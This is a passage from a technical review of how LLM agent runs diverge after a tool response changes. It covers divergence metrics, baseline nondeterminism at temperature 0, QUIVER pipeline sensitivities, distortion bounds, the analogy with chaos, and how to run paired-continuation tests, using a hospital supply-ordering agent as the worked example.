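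The average gap of 19.7 points depends heavily on the models involved. In the 48 combinations without a Qwen model, the gap averaged 11.1 points, which implies roughly 40 points in the other 20. A Qwen model also wrote most of the rewrites and judged the answers. A second judge from another model family agreed with the Qwen judge only moderately and found a positive gap in 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo then tested an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the main experiment. Its average gap over the six comparable combinations was 0.84 points. Someone who runs a capable model should therefore not expect a gap close to 19.7 points.

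The 1,800 trajectories in which the first action stayed the same and the reasoning drifted from step 2 onward also came from the eleventh model. Similarity was lower after rewordings than after presentation changes, by 0.056 at step 2, 0.093 at step 3 and 0.088 at step 4. Cascade depth was 0.17 steps greater after rewordings, or about one more affected step in every six runs. This difference is small, but statistically clear with this many runs. In the main experiment, cascade depth was reliably greater after rewordings only on the simpler mathematics problems, where the difference was 0.38 steps.

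Earlier versions of the paper claimed that rewordings make runs split sooner and make agents less likely to correct themselves, but Zhang and Guo withdrew both claims. In the new trajectories, runs split 0.16 steps later after rewordings, and the rates of self-correction (2.4% and 2.0%) did not differ significantly.

These results transfer to tool responses only by analogy. A question defines the task from the start, whereas a tool response arrives partway through, among other evidence. Variant A resembles a presentation change, but variants B and C change a fact, which the study did not test. Zhang and Guo compared each rewritten question with a single original run and report no repeats of the unaltered question, so some of the changed answers would have differed even without the rewriting. This background variation affects rewordings and presentation changes alike, so it should largely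 cancel out when their rates are compared, but it remains in each rate.

### Recursive semantic divergence

The measures so far give the same weight to a difference whether it comes early or late. Abichandani and colleagues add up differences over the rest of a run and give later ones less weight. They adapted the idea of bisimulation from reinforcement learning, where two states are equivalent if they bring the same immediate reward and lead on to states that are themselves equivalent. In their version, the difference between the agents' actions replaces the difference in reward. A judge model compares the two actions at each step and assigns

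- 0 if they are equivalent;
- 0.5 if their equivalence is unclear;
- 1 if they contradict each other.

If *d* is this distance, the divergence between two states *s* and *s′* is

U(s, s′) = E[d(a, a′)] + γ E[U(s_next, s′_next)],

where E is the average over possible runs, *a* and *a′* are the next actions, and γ is a discount that they set to 0.8. For a single pair of runs, this works out as

d_0 + 0.8 d_1 + 0.64 d_2 + 0.51 d_3 + …,

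which can never exceed 5.

The formula accepts any two states, so a tester can apply it to a history with the original tool response and one with an altered response. Abichandani and colleagues mainly apply it to a state paired with itself, which gives the expected divergence between two independent runs from the same state. They prove that if this value is 0.1, the two runs contradict each other at the next step at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the probability falls on a single group of equivalent actions. They also trained a small network to estimate the value from the history alone, so an operator could find unstable points in a run before it finishes.

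The score depends on which model judges the pairs. GPT-4.1 classified 97.6% of pairs with the same tool and arguments as equivalent, and 93.9% of pairs with the same tool but different arguments as contradictory. Other large language models gave the same label as GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of sampled pairs, but an older model built for comparing ordinary sentences did so on only 42%.

The measure compares actions strictly by position, so a harmless change of order gets a high score. In an example from the paper, one run books a hotel and then a flight, the other books them in the opposite order, and both end with the same confirmation. The score is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.44 for three steps. A serious difference ten steps after the first adds only 0.11.

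A low score also doesn't show whether the agent is right. When Abichandani and colleagues trained models to lower it, the relative variation in how quickly agents made progress fell in seven of eight settings. It rose in the eighth, largely because the trained model failed more often on one task. Its results on that task became less spread out while its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

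### End states and outcomes

Many operators care less about an agent's steps than about the end state, which they can compare by checking the databases, files, orders and sent messages after both runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes this view of business processes and treats different trajectories as a problem only if they produce a relevant difference in the end state. The operator has to define in advance which differences are relevant, because timestamps and order numbers will almost always differ between two runs.

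Comparing end states can miss differences in the steps that led to them. If the agent in one run orders saline and then cancels, the two runs' stock records may match even though the supplier has charged a fee or packed the goods. The comparison also leaves out the agent's closing message unless the operator adds it.

A change of outcome, such as a different final answer or a success that becomes a failure, is a coarse measure of how far two runs differ. It is simple to explain and often the easiest to collect. However, it treats all failures alike, so a run that orders nothing when stock is low counts the same as one that orders 5,000 bags. An average success rate is even coarser, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an altered response makes five tasks fail and five others succeed, the rate stays the same.

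### The measures applied to the supply agent

The table compares four runs with the normal supply round, in which the stock tool returns 52 units. One of the four also receives the normal response but looks up the second and third items in the opposite order. Each step is one tool call with at least one argument, and the report text is the only argument at step 11. Recursive divergence starts at step 3, and any difference in tool or arguments counts as 1.

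| Run | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Recursive divergence | End state | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, fields reordered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Same | Succeeds |
| Two lookups swapped | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.80 | Same | Succeeds |
| Variant B, 51 units | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.17 | Report differs by one unit | Succeeds |
| Variant C, 48 units | 0.86 | 0.17 | 4.46 | Extra order, smaller budget, different report | Fails |

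Variant C adds two calls to a run of 12, which gives a tool sequence similarity of 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. The added calls also shift every later step by two positions. Only steps 1 and 2 still match the normal run by position, so argument consistency falls to 2/12, and recursive divergence reaches the maximum for ten compared steps. Yet the agent makes all seven remaining stock lookups with the same arguments as in the normal run. Matching the calls by content before comparing their arguments would avoid counting these lookups as different.

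Recursive divergence is more than ten times as high for the harmless swap as for variant B, which puts a wrong number in the report. For variant C, where the agent places an order it shouldn't, the similarity is 0.86, almost the same as Yagubyan's average of 0.87 for repeated runs with no change. An operator of this agent would do better to compare orders, budget and reports first, then use the tool calls to find where the runs separated.

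### How far unaltered runs differ

Baseline divergence is how far two runs differ when nothing is changed between them. In the largest study discussed here, Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

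The unaltered runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, on the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and 56 at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes its top-scoring token. For Qwen3-32B, the same change in temperature raised the median from 9 to 32. Because unaltered runs diverge this early, the first differing token is a poor measure of the effect of an altered tool response, unless the tester can make the agent's output repeatable.

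Success rates were much steadier. Between the best and worst of ten runs over all 500 tasks, the rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the version. It would be easy to conclude that runs take different routes but nearly always reach the same result. The results for individual tasks show otherwise, and Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures to bring this out:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds;
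- pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed.

If a task succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. Averaging over tasks gives the score for the agent.

DeepSWE-preview, on the more elaborate scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The difference, 37.4%, is how often five runs of a task include both a success and a failure. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

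An average over 500 tasks is steady even when the tasks are not. The figures below compare this agent with two imaginary agents that have the same average success rate:

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 | Standard deviation of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task always succeeds or always fails | 34.4% | 34.4% | 0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 52.9% | 15.5% | 1.5 points |
| Every task has a 34.4% chance of success | 87.9% | 0.5% | 2.1 points |

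Even if every result were a matter of luck, the overall rate would typically move by only about two points. An operator who sees a similar average before and after a tool update therefore can't infer that individual tasks are stable, or that the update caused a particular task to start failing.

The baseline varies between agents. Devstral-2, a larger model, solved 63.5% of tasks on the simpler scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so 27.1% of sets of five runs included both successes and failures. All the tasks were software repairs, and none of the agents shortened its history. An operator with a different model or task should measure the baseline for that setup instead of relying on these figures.

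### Why a temperature of 0 is not deterministic

At a temperature of 0, the model doesn't sample its tokens at random, but the scores it uses to choose them can still vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

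Despite rounding, identical requests get the same scores if the server does the same sums in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work by Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that servers process several users' requests together in batches, and that the batch size can affect how the server divides up the sums. The same request may therefore receive slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from different text.

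*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where more than one token is plausible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at a temperature of 0 in 12 runtime configurations and three number formats. According to a summary in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), batch size, the number and type of processors, and the number format all changed outputs and accuracy. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* also reports that serving software has begun to adopt calculation routines whose results don't depend on the batch. Operators who host the model may be able to use these routines, but customers of a commercial service usually can't choose them.

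Setting the temperature to 0 for a test can also change the agent's behavior. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate on the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. It also did not reduce the variation between runs, and for Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. An operator should normally test at the temperature used in deployment and measure the variation between runs.

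### Subtracting the baseline

The effect of a perturbation is the measured divergence minus the baseline, which is the divergence between unperturbed runs. Suppose the recursive divergence between runs with an altered stock response and runs with the original response averages 1.3, but runs with the original response differ from each other by an average of 1.2 because the agent often looks up items in a different order. The alteration then accounts for about 0.1, provided that runs with the altered response differ from each other as much as runs with the original do.

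This condition matters because an altered response can make an agent more or less consistent. For example, an agent might succeed in 50% of runs with the original response and 20% with the altered one. The outcomes of one original run and one altered run would then differ 50% of the time, and so would the outcomes of two original runs. Subtracting the second rate of difference from the first gives zero, even though the success rate has fallen by 30 percentage points.

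The remedy is to include the variation among altered runs:

excess = D(original, altered) − ½ [D(original, original) + D(altered, altered)],

where each *D* is the average divergence over pairs of separate runs. Two runs with the altered response differ 32% of the time in this example, so the excess is 50% − 41%, or 9%. For success and failure, the excess always equals the square of the difference in success rates, here 0.3². It is usually clearer to report the 30-point fall itself. The formula is more useful for paths and end states, which have no single rate to compare.

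An evaluation that compares the same tasks before and after a change still needs repeated runs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compared two modes of several coding agents on the same tasks, with one run per task in the main experiment. It used McNemar's test, which is based on the tasks that only one of the two modes solved. The researchers note that the test treats each outcome as fixed and does not show how much another run would differ. They therefore ran both modes twice more with one model, then judged smaller variations of their method against the spread between the three runs of the same mode.

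The number of runs required depends on the baseline and on the smallest effect worth finding. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

n = 2 ((z_{α/2} + z_β) σ / Δ)²,

where *n* is the number of runs for each version, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. At their median σ of 1.5 points, the formula gives

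| Difference in success rate | Runs of all 500 tasks, for each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

With only 50 tasks of a similar kind, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 88 runs of each version instead of nine. The total number of task attempts would be about the same.

The baseline can change over time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that commercial providers update models without announcement and replace the software that runs them, so it compares methods using runs from the same day. If an operator compares last month's runs using the old tool response with this week's runs using the new one, the difference may partly reflect a change in the model. Alternating between original and altered responses within one session tests both under the same conditions.

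## When a difference grows, fades or switches the path

Subtracting the baseline shows how large the effect of a changed response is at one point in the run. The effect on later steps depends on how the agent carries a difference from one step to the next. The simplest model multiplies the difference by a fixed number at each step. This accounts for growth and fading, but not for a single decision that switches the agent to a different plan.

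### A fixed gain per step

Let d_k be the difference between an altered and an unaltered run, *k* steps after the changed response, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If every step multiplies the difference by the same gain *s*, then

d_k = s^k × d_0.

The difference fades if *s* is below 1 and grows if *s* is above 1. Here are both cases for a starting difference of 0.10:

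| Steps after the change | Gain of 0.8 | Gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.619 |

With a gain of 1.2, the difference would pass 1 at step 13, but the scale ends at 1, so growth at a fixed rate can't continue indefinitely. A curve that flattens near the top means the runs are about as different as the measure can show, not that the agent is recovering.

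The shift in token probabilities after a failed response and the extra chance of an error in the two-state model, both from earlier sections, correspond to gains of 0.3 to 0.4. These results describe how differences in word choice and new errors fade, but they don't cover differences in orders or edited files.

Ordinary variation between runs can hide a fading effect. Suppose the gain is 0.8 and each step also adds 0.02 of unrelated difference. Two runs that start 0.10 apart will stay 0.10 apart, because 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.10. After ten steps, only 0.011 of that gap comes from the changed response. An operator who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the effect persists.

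### Why a threshold breaks the picture

In the supply round, the agent keeps its plan when the reading is 51 instead of 52, but adds an order when it is 48. These changes are 0.019 and 0.077 as fractions of 52. If the same decision counts as 0 and a different decision as 1, the gain at this step (the change in decision divided by the fractional change in the reading) is 0 for 51 and 13 for 48, so the average of 6.5 describes neither case.

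The result depends on the margin between the true stock and the limit of 50. Suppose the tool misreads the stock by up to three units, and every whole number from −3 to +3 is equally likely:

| True stock | Chance that the plan changes |
|---|---|
| 53 or more | 0% |
| 52 | 14% |
| 51 | 29% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 49 | 43% |
| 48 | 29% |
| 47 | 14% |
| 46 or less | 0% |

An operator can apply this to past logs before running any test. If the logged stock was between 47 and 52 on 10 of the last 200 mornings, misreadings of this size could have changed the saline plan on at most 5% of mornings. This works only if the rule is written down. If the instructions just tell the agent to order when stock is "running low", the limit depends on the model's scores for the possible actions, and the operator has to find it by experiment.

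The fixed-gain model also wrongly assumes that a difference reaches a later step only through the steps in between. After variant B, step 3 is the same as in the normal run, so the model predicts no difference from then on, but the report at step 11 differs. A 12-step run has 66 direct links from an earlier step to a later one, and the model includes only the 11 between neighbouring steps.

Physicists often picture switching as a ball in a landscape with two wells. After a small push the ball rolls back down, but a slightly larger push takes it over the ridge and into the other well. The starting points that lead to a well form its basin of attraction. For the stock rule, readings of 50 or more form one basin and readings below 50 form the other. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews such ideas and marks each as proved, measured or conjectured. In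 some mechanical systems, the boundary between basins is so jagged that neighbouring starting points end up in different wells. Farid lists basins for generated text only as a conjecture, so the landscape is a helpful picture but not an established description of how models behave.

### How QUIVER measures gains and thresholds

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) measure both gains and thresholds in working systems. They study pipelines, in which model calls and searches pass their outputs to each other along connections the developers laid out. Some have branches and loops, which makes them similar to agents, although an agent is freer to choose its next call.

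To compare two runs, they need a distance for each type of output:

- categories and yes/no values: 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ;
- sets: 1 minus the share of all items that appear in both;
- ranked lists: the edit distance, scaled to the length of the list;
- numbers: the difference divided by the larger of the two;
- text: 1 minus the similarity of the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

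The distance for an output with several fields is a weighted average of the fields' distances. Nilayam and Nayak suggest giving a field that decides the route twice the weight of a field that only provides context, but they used equal weights in their experiments.

They then calculate the sensitivity of each connection. If component *i* feeds component *j*, and d_i and d_j are the distances between two runs at those components, the sensitivity is

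σ_ij = average of d_j / d_i,

taken over pairs of runs in which d_i is above 0.01. A connection with a sensitivity above 1 amplifies differences, and one below 1 absorbs them. A separate measure, occurrence-lift, is the chance that *j* differs when *i* differs, minus the chance that *j* differs when *i* is the same. It shows how often a difference gets through, whatever its size.

To estimate the sensitivity of a longer route through the pipeline, they multiply the sensitivities of its connections. In one of their systems, the connection from a component that classifies the user's message to the planner has a sensitivity of 0.857, and the connection from the planner to the component that writes the answer has a sensitivity of 1.069. The product is 0.916, and the measured value for the whole route is 0.879. In a second comparison, the product is 0.356 and the measured value is 0.366. These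 close matches are encouraging, but there are only two. In the second, three routes connect the components, and the product covers only the strongest route.

The product also can't show what happens in a typical run. Suppose each of ten steps multiplies a difference by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average gain per step is 1, and the average difference after ten steps equals the starting difference. But the difference shrinks in 83% of runs, and it grows 58-fold if all ten steps multiply it by 1.5.

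Sensitivities describe changes of degree, so Nilayam and Nayak add a comparison of complete runs in three parts:

- **values:** how far the outputs differ;
- **path:** whether the runs made different routing decisions;
- **number of calls:** how many more or fewer times each component ran.

Variant B of the supply round differs from the normal run only in its values, and variant C differs in all three parts.

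Finally, they measure the bifurcation threshold, their term for the smallest change in a component's output that switches the path. They choose inputs that already put the system close to another decision, alter one component's output, and rerun the pipeline from that point with all other inputs held the same. For the supply agent with 52 units in stock, the threshold is a drop of three units, or a distance of 0.058. With 520 units, it is a drop of 471, or 0.91. The rule and the tool are the same in both cases, so a threshold applies only to the conditions under which it was measured.

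### What QUIVER found

Nilayam and Nayak tested two conversational assistants that companies use in production, which they call System P and System Q. They ran System P three times on each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 0 and compared the runs in pairs. Four of its connections show why an average sensitivity needs other figures beside it:

| Connection in System P | Average | Median | Occurrence-lift |
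|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter to search | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Planner to answer writer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Message classifier to planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Search to answer writer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The first two connections dampened the difference in 52% to 65% of pairs and enlarged it by more than half in another 12% to 23%, in a few cases up to about seven times. Their averages are close to 1 because these decreases and increases largely offset each other. Nilayam and Nayak trace many of the large increases to thresholds. For example, changing one word in a search query can be enough to bring back different documents.

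The sensitivity ratio d_j / d_i has no baseline subtracted, so any difference at *j* counts as an effect of *i*. The occurrence-lift shows this problem in the planner, whose output differed almost as often when the message classifier gave the same output as when it gave a different one. The planner's average sensitivity of 0.86 must therefore come largely from its own variation or from its other inputs.

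The same problem affects the highest figures. Nilayam and Nayak also tested a public pipeline that answers questions in five fixed steps. The connection from its first search query to its second has a sensitivity of 3.2, but most of this apparent amplification comes from dividing by small differences in the first query. When the first query was identical in both runs, the second still differed by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.31 over all pairs. Some of System Q's connections have averages of up to 9, and an operator should be equally cautious about those.

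The results for complete runs are easier to interpret:

| Pairs of runs | Different path | Different number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| System P, unaltered | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| System P, query rewriter altered | 37.5% | 9.5% |
| System Q, unaltered | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Fixed five-step chain, unaltered | 0% | 0% |

The fixed chain has no branches, so its path cannot change, but its outputs still differed by an average of 0.255. Removing a branch therefore eliminates one way for runs to diverge, but wrong values may still pass through the remaining steps.

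For System P, the rate of path changes rose from 12.9% to 37.5% when Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewriter's prompt with one of four variants. They take this as confirmation that upstream changes cause runs to split. Some of the rise must be real, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the first comes from all 500 inputs and the second from 115 inputs selected for being close to a decision boundary. Those 115 would probably have split more often than average even without a prompt change. Repeating them with the original prompt would give the right baseline.

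On the same inputs, flipping the classifier's label for the type of message changed the path in 36.5% of pairs, almost the same rate as for the rewriter, but the difference spread through the planner's text instead of the search results. Forcing a web search changed the path in 75.9% of pairs because it directly added a component to the run. Whether the path changes therefore depends partly on what the altered field controls, not just on how much it differs.

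In one sequence, a difference nearly vanished but still changed the plan. The rewriter's outputs differed by about 0.225 and the search results by 0.367, but the planner's outputs differed by only about 0.01. That small difference included a change in one category, and the run took another route. A monitor that tracked the average size of the difference would have shown it fading.

Nilayam and Nayak estimate the bifurcation threshold of the rewriter at about 0.25. This is an upper limit because the alterations were large. Their average distances were 0.70 to 0.75, and few were below 0.4. The sequence above starts slightly below the estimate, and in the unaltered runs, paths sometimes split even when the rewriter's outputs were identical. An operator therefore can't treat changes below 0.25 as safe, even in System P. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on either company system. Both systems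 are conversational assistants, so the rates may not carry over to agents that write code or place orders.

### A bound on accumulated distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, take a theoretical approach. They consider an agent that makes *T* tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each response gets a distortion score Δ_t between 0 (faithful) and 1 (completely distorted):

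Δ_t = (1 − λ) × mismatch in facts + λ × distance between embeddings.

The weight λ sets how much strict fact matching counts relative to similarity of meaning. Adding up the scores gives the cumulative distortion,

D(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the cumulative distortion, D(T), grows at most linearly with the number of calls, *T*, which they say rules out exponential failure. But each call can add at most 1 to D(T), so this limit holds whatever the agent does and can't show that errors don't compound. For example, an agent that is half wrong at each of ten calls has a cumulative distortion of 5, and so does one that is perfect for five calls and completely wrong for the next five, although only the second gets worse.

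The theorem itself concerns how far D(T) can rise above its average, and it depends on an assumption of decaying influence. Take two runs that are the same up to some call and then receive different responses. The assumption is that their distortion scores differ by at most 1 at that call, and by at most α, αβ, αβ² and so on at the calls after it, where α is at most 1 and β is below 1. (This is for a simple chain. If each response can influence *B* later queries, βB replaces β and must also be below 1.) One response can then change the total by at most

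c = 1 + α / (1 − β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.7, this is about 4.3, however long the run.

The proof follows a running forecast of the final total, updated after every call. On average the updates are zero, because any predictable change would already be part of the forecast. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Each update is at most *c*, and ups and downs partly cancel, so the forecast drifts roughly with the square root of the number of calls and not with the number itself. A standard result, Azuma's inequality, turns this into a limit: with probability at least 1 − η,

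D(T) < average of D(T) + c × √(2T ln(1/η)).

This part is not trivial, because without decaying influence one early response could shift every later score. For short runs, however, the limit is too loose to be useful. At ten calls and 95% probability, it is 33.5 above the average when α = 1 and β = 0.7, although the total cannot exceed 10. Even if the calls had no influence on each other, it would be 7.7 above the average. With an average distortion of 0.5 per call, the limit first drops below the maximum possible total at about 450 calls with this dependence, or 24 if the calls are independent.

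The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tools that returned stored answers. In the main test, with 50 chains of ten calls per model, total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B. Distortion stayed at 0.50 to 0.55 per call across the tests, which went up to 60 calls. This steady rate is better evidence against compounding than the linear bound is, because a growing error would have raised the later scores.

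The evidence has limits, though. Fan and colleagues set β, the probability that a query follows from earlier ones, so the decay they measured (0.68 to 0.71 when β was 0.7) largely reflects their own design. The longer tests had only six or eight chains per setting. Much of the distortion also came from wording, since moving all the weight from fact matching to similarity of meaning lowered the distortion score by about 80%. This change in scoring does not make an agent more accurate. In the supply report, 48 and 52 units would probably count as close in meaning by this measure.

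The assumption that a difference's influence fades is the one most likely to fail for an agent that acts on its environment, because the effect of a wrong order does not fade.

Fan and colleagues also derive how often an agent should re-ground, meaning check its information against an authoritative source. Influence falls below a chosen level ε after

log(ε) / log(β)

steps, rounded up. With β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, the answer is 9 steps, which they recommend as the interval. The recommendation has a logical problem. The formula gives 5 steps for β = 0.5, 29 for β = 0.9 and 149 for β = 0.98, so it calls for the fewest checks when errors last longest. In the conference abstract of the same work, Fan and colleagues advise the opposite, namely more frequent re-grounding as dependence becomes stronger. That advice makes more sense. The formula estimates how long an uncorrected error remains influential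 under their assumptions, and an operator who wants to prevent harm has to check well before then. For the supply agent, the time to repeat the stock query is just before the order, wherever that falls in the run.

### Lyapunov exponents and the comparison with chaos

People sometimes describe agents as chaotic, by analogy with the weather. In a chaotic system, the future follows fully from the present and stays within bounds, but the smallest difference in the starting point grows exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent Λ measures the rate of growth:

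difference after *k* steps ≈ starting difference × e^(Λk).

This is the fixed-gain model in another notation, with Λ = ln(s). A gain of 0.8 corresponds to an exponent of −0.22 and a gain of 1.2 to an exponent of 0.18. A positive exponent limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Farid explains that a difference of size δ reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ) / Λ steps. With a gain of 1.2, a difference of 0.01 takes 25 steps and a difference of 0.0001 takes 51, so measuring the starting point a hundred times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 25 steps.

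Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this behaviour in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They converted each prompt into the numbers the model uses internally and added a random change far too small to correspond to different words. The model then always chose its top-scoring token. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first generated identical text while the difference remained in the model's internal state, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually the runs differed by one token. Each then continued from different text, and they quickly diverged.

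Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly because the difference jumped instead of growing smoothly. Jaca and colleagues attribute this to the model having to choose whole tokens, which they say prevents a robust estimate of the exponent. They therefore also measure sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first flip.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how many previous tokens the model could read at each step. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, but with other very small windows they separated almost at once. At intermediate sizes, the model generated enough identical text to push the altered prompt out of the window before any token differed, and the runs stayed identical for the rest of the test. With larger windows, the model could still read the altered prompt, and the runs eventually separated. A difference in an agent's history may likewise disappear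 permanently if the history is shortened before the difference affects any action, but the study did not test agents.

Does "chaos" fit, then? The sensitivity is real, and it matches the early splits between identical runs that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. Jaca and colleagues also found that several parts of the model enlarge small internal differences while others hold them in check, a combination typical of chaotic systems. But some parts of the definition do not carry over to an agent:

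- A tool response consists of text, so the smallest possible change is one token, whereas chaos concerns differences of any size, however small.
- Sampling can separate two runs that start out identical. When Jaca and colleagues switched it on, the geometric structure that they interpret as chaos broke down in the model's last layer.
- The history gets longer at every step, as Farid notes, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Standard results about long-run behaviour need changes before they apply.

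The comparison with chaos can also mislead in practice, because it concerns how far texts diverge, not outcomes. When a stock figure changes, the agent's behavior is more accurately described as "sensitive near a threshold" than as "chaotic", and the operator can then look for the threshold.

Farid treats the divergence of nearby generations as measured, but lists its exponent for ordinary text generation as an open problem. The closest measurement he cites is by Jones, who found positive exponents in a modified system that feeds the model an average over possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. That modification removes the step of choosing a token, which is when a dormant difference becomes visible in ordinary generation.

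### The gap in the evidence on agents

None of these experiments changed a tool response, let the agent choose its next call freely, and then tracked the difference step by step. Nilayam and Nayak altered the outputs of model components in pipelines. Fan and colleagues scored chains of calls without altering a response, and Jaca and colleagues studied a model without tools. The closest results for agents are the two gains of 0.3 to 0.4 mentioned above, and neither covers changes to the environment. How often real tool responses fall close to a threshold is also unknown and will differ between deployments.

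An operator who fills this gap for a particular agent should record the whole range of results, not just the average. Suppose the difference fades to 0 in 95 of 100 paired continuations, and in the other five the agent switches to a completely different plan, with a final difference of 1. The average is 0.05. A slight change of wording in every run could produce the same average, but only the switched plans could leave a ward with the wrong amount of saline.

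## Testing one change: altering a response and continuing from the same state

An operator can measure the effect of a changed response on a particular agent by running a paired continuation. This means restoring the agent and its environment to one moment in a run, then letting the agent continue several times with the original tool response and several times with an altered one. The procedure is as follows:

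1. Choose the runs and the tool response to alter.
2. Restore the environment and the agent's history to that point.
3. Check the restoration against the original run.
4. Alter the response.
5. Let the agent continue several times.
6. Let it continue equally often with the response unaltered.
7. Compare the outcomes and paths of the two sets of runs (the two "arms" of the test).

### Choosing the runs and the response

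If a tool has already changed, the operator can estimate the average effect by testing a random sample of its calls. To find out how bad the effect can get, it is better to test calls whose results fall near a decision threshold, such as stock readings just above 50, or calls just before a mutating step (an action that changes the environment).

Reading transcripts is a poor way to find the steps that matter. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They then restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each marked step. At 64 of the 95 steps they tested, the success rate was no lower after the step than before it. Their own search runs eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then adds more wherever the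 success rate drops by 25 percentage points or more. It takes more compute, averaging 331 continuations per failed run.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. The same agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, always succeeding on 77 and never on 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and Shen and colleagues took their failed runs from these. Small changes in the success rate are easiest to detect on such tasks, but the result on them doesn't apply to all tasks. If an altered response lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on the 21 mixed tasks and has no effect on the other 129, the overall rate falls by 1.4 points.

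### Restoring the environment and the history

The tester can restore the environment at the chosen step by loading a snapshot (a saved copy) or by starting afresh and repeating the recorded tool calls up to that step. Shen and colleagues combine the two methods by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated set of files and programs) and saving a copy every few steps, so that later continuations can start from the nearest copy. The agent gets only the recorded messages up to the chosen step and the steps left in its original budget, because a larger budget could raise its success rate for reasons unrelated to the response. If the agent had already shortened its history, the tester has to restore the shortened text that the model received.

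Outside services rarely offer snapshots, so the supply agent's test needs a stand-in for the supplier's ordering system, which also avoids placing real orders. The stand-in must do more than play back recorded responses, because after a reading of 48 the agent would make a supplier lookup, and the original run has no recorded response for one.

### Checking the restoration

After every repeated command, Shen and colleagues compare the new response and the state of the files with the recording. They ignore values that normally vary, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and drop the run if anything else differs. Of 94 runs, 70 passed. In the other 24, the tools also printed other values that vary from run to run, so the tools in the remaining sample are more repeatable than usual.

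Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that restoring a byte-identical snapshot does not guarantee the same continuation. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated tool environment and continued from each with a fixed script, without a language model. The simulator made tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%. The continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

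The cause was that the snapshots did not save the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. A program generates such a sequence from a starting value, and the same starting value always produces the same sequence. If the live run had used 30 numbers when the tester took the snapshot, it would continue with number 31, but the restored copy would start again at number 1, so different tool calls would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

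Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states, even where they differed from the live run, because all five started from the same wrong position. A useful check therefore compares a restored copy with the live run, or with a separate run that repeats the recorded steps from the beginning.

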